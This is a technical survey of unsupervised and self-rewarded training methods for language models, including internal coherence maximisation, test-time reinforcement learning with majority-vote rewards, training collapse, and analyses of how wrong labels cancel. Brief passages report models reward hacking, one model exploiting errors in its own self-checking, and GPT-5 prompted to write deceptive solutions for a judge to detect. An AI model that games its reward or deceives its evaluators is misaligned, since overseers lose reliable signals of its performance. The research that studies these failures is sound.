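They also found that the prompts in the original experiments ended with a stray space. Llama's training data rarely contains a separate space token followed by a word, so the model tends to continue with a number. This slightly lowered the scores of prompts without examples and had a larger effect on prompts with random labels, which made these simple alternatives to ICM look weaker than they were.

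The ICM team doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the ablation. Wen's forum comments up to June 2026 don't discuss it, although Wen writes in one of them that such methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

### More data

For maths, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, Wen and colleagues used training sets of about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The full maths and Alpaca datasets are more than ten times as large, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000 examples. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 points with gold labels. It did not improve with most of the label-free methods, and with some it fell to 50–55%, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

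The drop happened when the model kept relabelling the data during training. Fixing the labels beforehand prevented it, but then the extra data gave no benefit for the methods that start from random labels or bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. Their explanation is that a small fine-tuning run mostly brings out skills the model already has, for which its own labels are good enough, whereas a large run with gold labels teaches it something new. This could also explain why 5,000 human labels beat ICM with Claude 4 Sonnet, particularly on the hardest questions.

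If this is right, a near-tie with gold labels on 2,000 examples is weak evidence that coherence can replace them, because it may only mean that 2,000 gold labels don't teach a model much. The datasets were also easy, with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims and no feature more prominent than the one the researchers wanted. When Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, no method they tried was reliable.

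### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. (Qiu also co-authored the ablation.) They define the coherence χ of a set of answers a₁ … aₙ as the logarithm of its joint probability under a pretrained model:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and some other sauce for burgers, and between ketchup and some other sauce for fries. If we guess a person's two sauces separately, mustard and ketchup (35% each) are both more likely than mayonnaise (30%). But the pair "mustard and ketchup" has a probability of 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the best joint guess, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. The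 best answers to related questions can therefore differ depending on whether we answer them together or separately.

Coherence also measures how briefly a set of answers can be described, which gives the theory its main result. The best possible code for an answer with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so −χ is the number of bits needed to write down the whole set. The most coherent answers therefore have the shortest description. Penalising long descriptions is a standard way to stop a learner from memorising its data instead of finding a pattern, and Qiu and colleagues show that maximising coherence does the same thing.

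ICM is closely related to this but not an exact case of it. Coherence predicts each answer from the ones before it, while mutual predictability uses all the others. If 1% of people put honey on both burgers and fries and nobody puts it on only one of them, each choice predicts the other perfectly, so honey's mutual predictability is as high as mayonnaise's. But honey's coherence is far lower, at −6.6, because the first choice is so unlikely.

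Coherence does not rule out the trivial answer of labelling every claim "true". Suppose a model that has seen k labels, all of them "true", gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of being "true". Encoding the label "true" for all 1,000 claims then takes log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. If the model could predict every correct label with a probability of 0.9, the correct labels would take 1,000 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 152 bits. A search for the shortest description would therefore choose the useless all-"true" labelling, and ICM failed in this way on Alpaca without the logical rules.

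### What the theory predicts

The formal guarantee concerns a learner that has some gold labels. Suppose N randomly chosen questions have gold labels, and compare accuracy on those with accuracy on all questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For the 152-bit set of labels and δ = 0.05, this comes to 39 percentage points with 1,000 gold labels and 4 points with 100,000. With no gold labels, the formula gives no guarantee.

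Qiu and colleagues reply that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They prove that a particular lower bound on accuracy in bad cases is highest when coherence is measured with the model closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They suggest using a pretrained language model because it has seen the most data. They acknowledge that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical questions, and that they haven't compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment. The step that matters most for ICM, that maximising coherence without gold labels amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty, is a conjecture supported only by an informal argument.

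Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what people write, which is close to producing correct answers only where people are usually right. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that the search might settle on something coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They answer that such theories contradict so much of the pretraining data that their coherence will be low. This relies on Lewis's second condition, because agreement counts as evidence only if the pretrained model has some credibility to begin with. They leave open whether that credibility is enough to pick out a single best set of answers. A popular misconception would be a harder case than a conspiracy theory, because the pretraining data may support it.

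The theory predicts that elicitation will work better with pretrained models that are closer to the truth, and ICM did match gold labels on TruthfulQA more closely with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 8-billion one. It also predicts that elicitation will fail for an arbitrary rule that nothing in pretraining makes likely, such as a preference for poems about the sun. Elicitation should go wrong if the unlabelled questions greatly outnumber the relevant examples in the pretraining data, because the model's own answers then outweigh what it learned in pretraining. This could explain the failures with 30,000 examples, but nobody has tested whether it does.

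Qiu and colleagues' own experiments are small. In one, they used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. The deceptive solutions got higher probabilities when judged one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when the score was how much more probable about five related solutions were together than separately. This is the best evidence that coherence across questions can show something that judging each answer alone misses, although GPT-5 was prompted to deceive and real errors may look different.

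In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 100 maths problems and then repeatedly redid some of its answers with other answers of its own in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Early versions sometimes settled on coherent but poor answers, so Qiu and colleagues made half of the new answers depend only on the original prompt. They also recommend stopping once accuracy starts to fall, which a developer can only detect with some gold labels.

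## Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting was first used to answer questions, not to train models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues sampled several solutions to a problem from a language model and returned the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the simplest way to use more computing power on an answer. Fine-tuning the model on the winning solutions avoids having to repeat the vote for every new question.

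When a model is rewarded for matching its own majority vote, it votes, trains on the result and then votes again, so its labels change as it learns. This can improve the labels, but it can also make the model's mistakes increasingly common.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). It trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers and then measures accuracy on the same questions. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. If ŷ is the most common final answer, the reward for a solution that ends in yᵢ is

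R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = ŷ, and 0 otherwise

The GRPO update uses only 32 of the 64 solutions to save computation. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from school competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
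| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large on maths but much smaller on GPQA, where one model got slightly worse. Most of these models started not far above the 25% they would get by guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so their votes contained little information.

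Some of the improvement on maths probably comes from the model learning to finish its solutions and state an answer clearly, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty wasn't what held it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

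Zuo and colleagues compared their results with one possible ceiling, the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote, which supplies the first labels. On AMC, single attempts by the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat the untrained model's vote over 16 attempts by more than 20 points, so the labels must have improved along with the model.

The other ceiling is training on gold labels for the same questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the learning curves for votes and gold labels were close, but the gap can be much wider on harder questions. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways. On AIME 2024 it reached 22.1% with votes and 62.7% with gold labels, and on AMC it reached 52.3% and 82.6%. A model can memorise the test answers it trains on, so the gold-label scores overstate what it learnt about mathematics.

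Training on the majority answer helped on AIME 2024 even though that answer was usually wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority answer was right for 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the majority answer, so they correctly got 0 even when the majority answer was also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

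The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose that out of 64 attempts, 10 share one wrong answer, 3 are right, and 51 are wrong in other ways. The rewards are correct for those 51 attempts, or 80%, but training makes only the 10 attempts with the shared wrong answer more likely. Yang, Xia and colleagues argue that rewarding agreement this way is a major reason these models converge quickly and then stop improving. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which errors on different questions can cancel within a batch.

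### Answers that don't match word for word

Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for explanations or advice. One solution is to group answers by meaning. EMPO, one of the methods that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) survey in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewards an answer y by the share of the G sampled answers that fall in its group C(y):

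r(y) = |C(y)| / G

In the earlier example, five attempts gave 46, two gave 52 and one gave 47, so EMPO's rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, whereas a plain majority vote gives both less common answers −1.29. EMPO therefore penalizes the second most common answer less than a majority vote does, which helps when that answer is correct and hurts when it is a common error.

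*Compute as Teacher* (CaT), a 2025 method from Jayalath and colleagues, has a frozen copy of the model combine all the attempts into a new answer instead of taking a vote. For open-ended tasks, CaT turns this answer into a checklist and rewards each attempt for the items it satisfies. The combined answer can differ from every attempt, so it can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. But its quality depends on the frozen copy, which makes that copy another kind of reference model.

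### Sharpening

He and colleagues give a mathematical account of what a vote reward does to a single question. Their version of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the model fully optimised this objective in one round, it would multiply the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

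p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds.

He and colleagues' theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that its probability rises in every round. Under these assumptions, the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, and the solutions leading to that answer keep their original relative probabilities. They call this sharpening, because training strengthens preferences the model already had. They extend the analysis to other rewards computed from a model's own outputs, including low entropy and self-certainty. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that a majority-vote reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1.

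The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only part of the distance, and a probability that keeps rising doesn't have to reach 1. The assumption that the majority never changes matters more. If it held for every question, a model's final accuracy would equal the accuracy of its first vote, yet TTRL beat that by more than 20 points on AMC. The majority must have switched from wrong to right on many questions, probably because all the questions update the same parameters, so training on one changes the answers to others. The theorem leaves this out because it treats each question on its own.

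When He and colleagues trained on one question at a time, the results were closer to the theory. They took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each, using an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse.

### Rise and fall

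He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the vote reward. At first, it was as accurate as a model trained on gold labels, or more accurate, on three competition tests. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern known as collapse. They varied four training settings across five reference-free rewards, and almost every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

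Performance declined with every reward, but most slowly with voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short solutions, because each extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Others had seen similar failures. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same vote reward under the name Self-Rewarded Training. Later papers cite their work as evidence that long training leads to reward hacking. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of three Qwen models dropped sharply during training with a majority-vote reward.

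He et al. used collapse as a test for choosing which model to train. Their Model Collapse Step is the first step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which happens when nearly all attempts agree on wrong answers. In seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, it came after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. Testing all seven models took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with gold labels.

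They present the test as needing no gold labels. But they define a correct reward as one that matches the gold-label reward, so anyone using the test as described would need those labels.

### Training on a small set of questions

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeat runs of each size, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Training on the 40 questions of a single competition was also stable and improved accuracy on a different competition.

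Their explanation is that a model can learn to repeat its answers to a few problems without changing much else. As evidence, they found that the outputs of models trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model's outputs as those of models trained on 32. That fits the explanation but isn't strong support for it, since a twofold difference is small compared with the difference between stability and collapse.

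Even when average accuracy holds up on a small set, the model can get worse at individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 77.2% to 81.0%, but the model got worse on 13.8% of problems, and only 0.6% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the gain came from problems the model could already sometimes solve. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of problems.

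They report the worst damage with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems and 0.2% became solvable. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. The drop on the damaged problems reportedly averaged 63 points, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points. Yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and no large group of problems improved nearly enough to make up the difference. They may have measured per-problem changes and overall accuracy differently, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

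### Checks from outside the vote

He et al. contrast rewards computed from a model's own preferences with rewards from external checks. A compiler can test a program and a proof checker can test a proof without relying on the model's judgment. For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so the reward can stay reliable as the model improves.

They tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking that 3 × 5 + 9 = 24 is easier than working out how to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. They trained two base models on 4,000 puzzles, with the model itself judging whether each of its expressions reached the target. Both models ended up more accurate than with an entropy reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, when the model began to exploit errors in its own checking, but that share then recovered while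 the number of solved puzzles kept rising.

This check is only loosely external, because the model being trained did the checking. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. Its instruction-tuned version learned with both, and improved from just above 60% to over 80%. Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging model, which had to decide whether the answer to a maths problem was correct, eventually collapsed. Checking sums is much easier than judging such answers, which may explain the difference.

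*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to the vote. In its example without the tool, a popular wrong answer wins the first vote and gains a larger share in each later round. Checking answers with a tool can break this cycle, but only for questions a tool can check.

### A model that answered 0 to everything

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems, rewarding them for matching the majority answer. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, kept improving. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

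By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was giving the same final answer, 0, to every problem. One problem asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. Another problem asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula but again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so each got the full reward.

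Attempts that ignore a hard problem and answer 0 always agree, while attempts to solve it may well disagree. Once every attempt answers 0, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't move the model away from 0. The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this outcome, because 0 is very unlikely to have won the first vote on the sucrose problem. The habit must have spread from one problem to another.

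A logical check would have caught this failure, because the answer 0 contradicts the reasoning just above it. Majority voting only compares final answers with each other.

Rahman and colleagues also asked why Qwen models coped better than Llama models. In a separate experiment, they trained models with gold labels on only eight maths problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. But by that point Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 29.7 points and Llama's by 10.8. Llama seems to have memorised the eight answers, while Qwen learned methods that worked on other problems.

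Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each solution's reasoning supported its final answer. On maths, Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's did. The cause seems to be how well pretraining prepared the model for the subject, not something specific to the Qwen family. Qwen also learned quickly and generalised poorly on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

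They then tried to repair Llama-3.2-3B. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. With the vote reward, this version improved more than any other they tried. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work, even after the extra pretraining. Although the vote reward itself needed no labels, the successful runs relied on gold labels to keep only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and to remove training problems that a model always or never solved.

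### Which answer wins

A model trained to give its own most common answer usually settles on one answer to each question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tried to predict that answer before training starts. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options, so each answer was a single letter. In a typical setting, each round of training samples eight letters from the model and rewards the most common one. This repeats until one letter reaches a probability of 95%, a point they call lock-in. They kept training on 1,792 questions after lock-in, and the model's answer didn't change on any of them.

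The reward favours whichever answer is ahead, so a lead tends to grow. But if two answers start close together, a small sample can easily give the runner-up several early majorities, and then the runner-up's lead grows instead. In the simplest case, where changing the score of one answer doesn't affect the others, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

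Here g is the initial gap between the two answers' scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Z is a standard normal variable, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the noise from the sampled votes. The runner-up wins 31% of the time if the gap is half as large as the noise σ√η, 16% if the gap equals the noise, and 2% if the gap is twice as large. Smaller steps help the initial leader because each sample has less influence. Dividing the step size by four halves the noise.

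In a real network, updating one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Suppose B is in first place and D in second, and training lowers F's score. If the network treats F and B similarly, B's score will fall too, and D may overtake B even without luck. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training, using a matrix called a kernel, which records how much a change in one answer's score moves each of the others.

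They simulated training on each question 2,000 times, assuming the links would stay as they were at the start. They then trained real models and scored the predictions of whether the initial leader would win. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) for runs whose outcome was in doubt.

| Model | Simulation with links | Formula with links | Formula without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
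| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The links account for most of the predictive power. The simulation also beat a logistic regression that Hwang and colleagues fitted to the actual outcomes, by 0.057 to 0.084 in the main experiments. Its probabilities were better at ranking the questions than at giving exact odds. They were overconfident for the two smaller models and underconfident for the largest.

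The answer that is most common at the start is less likely to win when a model trains on many questions together. With 64 questions sharing the same parameters, it won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%, while training on the same questions separately would have given 83%. This undermines the sharpening theorem's assumption that the majority never changes. A change can correct a wrong answer, since for Qwen2.5-1.5B the most common answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Hwang and colleagues selected questions to cover a range of gaps between the top two answers, so these shares don't describe an ordinary test.

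Single-letter answers are also very different from the pages of reasoning that most vote-reward methods train on, and the theory doesn't yet cover free-form answers. If it could be extended to them, a developer could find the questions whose outcome is still undecided and use a few gold labels on those.

### Safeguards

Lin, Kuai and colleagues instead look for a warning sign during training. They track the flip rate, the share of recent steps in which the majority answer to a question changed, which requires no gold labels. It typically peaks early and then falls as the model settles on an answer, and accuracy visibly drops only afterwards. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama eventually got wrong or got worse at, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

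TTRL-Guard reduces the reward while the majority answer is still changing. It also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing. Once the model has settled on an answer to a disputed question, TTRL-Guard sometimes skips the update, since that answer may be wrong.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
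|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

These are average accuracies (%) on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved most on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two or three problems. For Llama, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, though the doubts about how that share was measured apply here too. TTRL-Guard works best when the model's starting accuracy is roughly 30–70%. It also needs separate tuning for each dataset, which is awkward for a method meant for data without labels.

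Yang, Xia and colleagues use two other safeguards. They weight each vote by the model's confidence, which they calibrate using attempts from earlier steps, and they shrink the updates for questions on which the model gives very few different answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the better of their two versions raised average accuracy on three maths tests from 51.6% to about 53.8%. Training on gold labels raised it to 78.7%, a gain more than ten times as large.

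Another approach is to update fewer tokens. SPINE, one of several variants listed in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), trains only on the tokens where the model is least certain how to continue. In the terms of the original proposal, the vote determines the sign of Φ, and only these high-entropy tokens get a Φ.

There is a limit to what any of these safeguards can do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for a wrong vote. The sample may be unlucky, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong. For a yes/no question that the model answers correctly with probability ρ, the chance that m attempts produce a different majority from the model's most likely answer is at most

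exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is 0.7, a vote of 33 attempts is wrong at most about 7% of the time. If ρ is 0.3, the vote is wrong at least about 93% of the time, and more samples make a wrong label more likely, as in Condorcet's theorem.

Their own method therefore deals only with unlucky samples. It makes preference training more cautious on questions with weak majorities by giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current model already ranks in the same order as the vote. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. When the model is confidently wrong, the majority is strong, so the method treats the wrong label as reliable.

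## Why wrong majority labels can cancel out

If the sharpening theorem held exactly, training on votes could only make a model worse on questions where the majority answer is wrong. He et al. tested an extreme case by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the vote reward on only 32 maths problems, chosen from about 17,000 because a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes on each. After the first 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but the model's accuracy rose on two competitions outside the training set, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

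Their explanation is that a small set changes little beyond the answers to its own problems. That could account for the lack of harm but not for the improvement.

The gain from He and colleagues' 32 problems may come from the model learning something simpler than mathematics, such as putting its final answer in a box. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems labelled with the model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had reported that such labels lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the "wrong" labels were correct. Once they removed these, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained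 model on single attempts but solved fewer problems when both had several attempts.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang argue more generally that a wrong label does lasting damage only if it pushes the model in the same direction as many other wrong labels.

### One update from many questions

A training step adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch, so each question affects the answers to the others. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. On all three models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output in a batch of 64 questions.

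A wrong label has little effect on its own question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and some correct attempts. By a linear estimate, the update based on majority labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions, because the rest of the batch moved the model in that direction.

The wrong labels could still do harm if they push the model in the same direction. Suppose 100 questions each push the parameters one step north, and the 50 with wrong labels also push three steps east or west. If each sideways push is east or west at random, the 50 typically add up to about 3 × √50 ≈ 21 steps, compared with 100 steps north. If all 50 are east, they add up to 150 steps, and the parameters move mostly in the wrong direction.

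### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the update from the votes into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

G_gold is the update that gold labels would have given on the same answers. The *shrinkage* β is the fraction of G_gold missing from the vote update, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* E is the part of the vote update at right angles to G_gold, and its size relative to G_gold is R = |E| / |G_gold|.

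If each gold reward flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. Flipping 20% of rewards therefore leaves an expected update 60% as large and in the same direction, while flipping 50% reduces it to zero.

Majority votes don't make errors at random, so Wilson and colleagues derived a formula for their misdirection:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g)

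B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is now the share whose majority answer is wrong. s_e is the typical size of one question's error, and s_g is the typical size of its gold gradient. The two ρ values measure how much the errors and the gold gradients each share a direction across questions. Each ρ is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if all the vectors are identical.

As the batch grows, R falls towards zero if the errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0), whatever the error rate. If they do share a direction, R levels off at ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g). The table gives R for errors as large as the gold gradients, with ρ_g at 0.02, close to the value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

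| Questions in the batch | 50% wrong, unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | 50% wrong, shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) | 10% wrong, shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In the largest batch, wrong labels on a tenth of the questions misdirect the model more than wrong labels on half of them if the errors in that tenth push the model in the same direction.

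Wrong majority labels can cancel out even though Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error includes the full share of questions with a wrong most common answer, however much data there is. An upper bound has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors, in which none cancel.

The formula covers only misdirection. If enough labels are wrong, shrinkage can remove the useful part of the update entirely, which may have happened when Zhu and Kang made every label wrong.

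### Comparing the two updates

Measuring the effect of wrong votes takes some care, because even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. Wilson and colleagues compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For two gold updates from separate halves of the questions, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across five models. They corrected for this by computing three cosines between the halves: X for a vote update and a gold update, Y for two gold updates, and Z for two vote updates. The corrected cosine is

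c = X / √(YZ)

The quantity c estimates how well updates from majority votes and updates from gold labels would agree if the batch were unlimited. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agreement was 0.399 between vote and gold updates (X), 0.438 between gold updates (Y) and 0.362 between vote updates (Z), so c is about 1. Vote updates agreed with gold updates slightly less than gold updates agreed with each other only because the vote updates were noisier. On all five models, c was between 0.997 and 1.013. Sampling error can push it above 1.

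They then compared other rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Shared direction of errors (ρ_e × 1,000) | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.011 |
| Gold, flipped by length | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.773 |
| Gold, flipped by length | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.287 |
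| Gold, flipped by length | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 41.6 | 0.969 |
| Length of the answer | – | 14.2 | −0.415 |

The length rule marks the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. These errors push the model towards short answers on every question, and by the time the error rate reaches 31%, the update points away from the one that gold labels would give. Randomly flipping labels at the same rates did not change the update's direction.

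The reward model and self-certainty also favour one kind of answer on every question. Their cosines were only a few hundredths below 1 here, though the gap was larger than sampling error would explain. On the two instruction-tuned Llama models, the cosine for the adjusted self-certainty reward dropped to 0.79 and 0.76. The damage depends on the size of the errors and whether they point towards or away from the gold update, as well as on how strongly they share a direction. The reward model's errors had the strongest shared direction in the table, but its cosine barely fell.

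These measurements leave out questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because gold labels give no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 questions. The votes still produce updates on many of them, which must be questions the model never got right. When Wilson and colleagues put these questions back, the corrected cosine stayed near 1 (0.985), but R for the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, so a real training step is much noisier than the main figures suggest.

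Random errors also did limited damage in some full training runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with no flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that Qwen models tolerated more wrong labels on maths than Llama models did. In Wilson and colleagues' data, gold gradients shared less of a common direction in the Llama models, which may explain the difference, because a batch of the same size then cancels less of the error.

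### Equal steps, unequal results

To see what happens during training, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of questions, once with majority-vote labels and once with gold labels. At step 20, the votes' errors still had almost no direction in common, and R had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between the two updates.

Another test used 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were not in the training data. Before training, the majority of 64 attempts was wrong on 66 of them. By step 20 of the vote run, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with about 7% from resampling alone. The model was not trained on votes for these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

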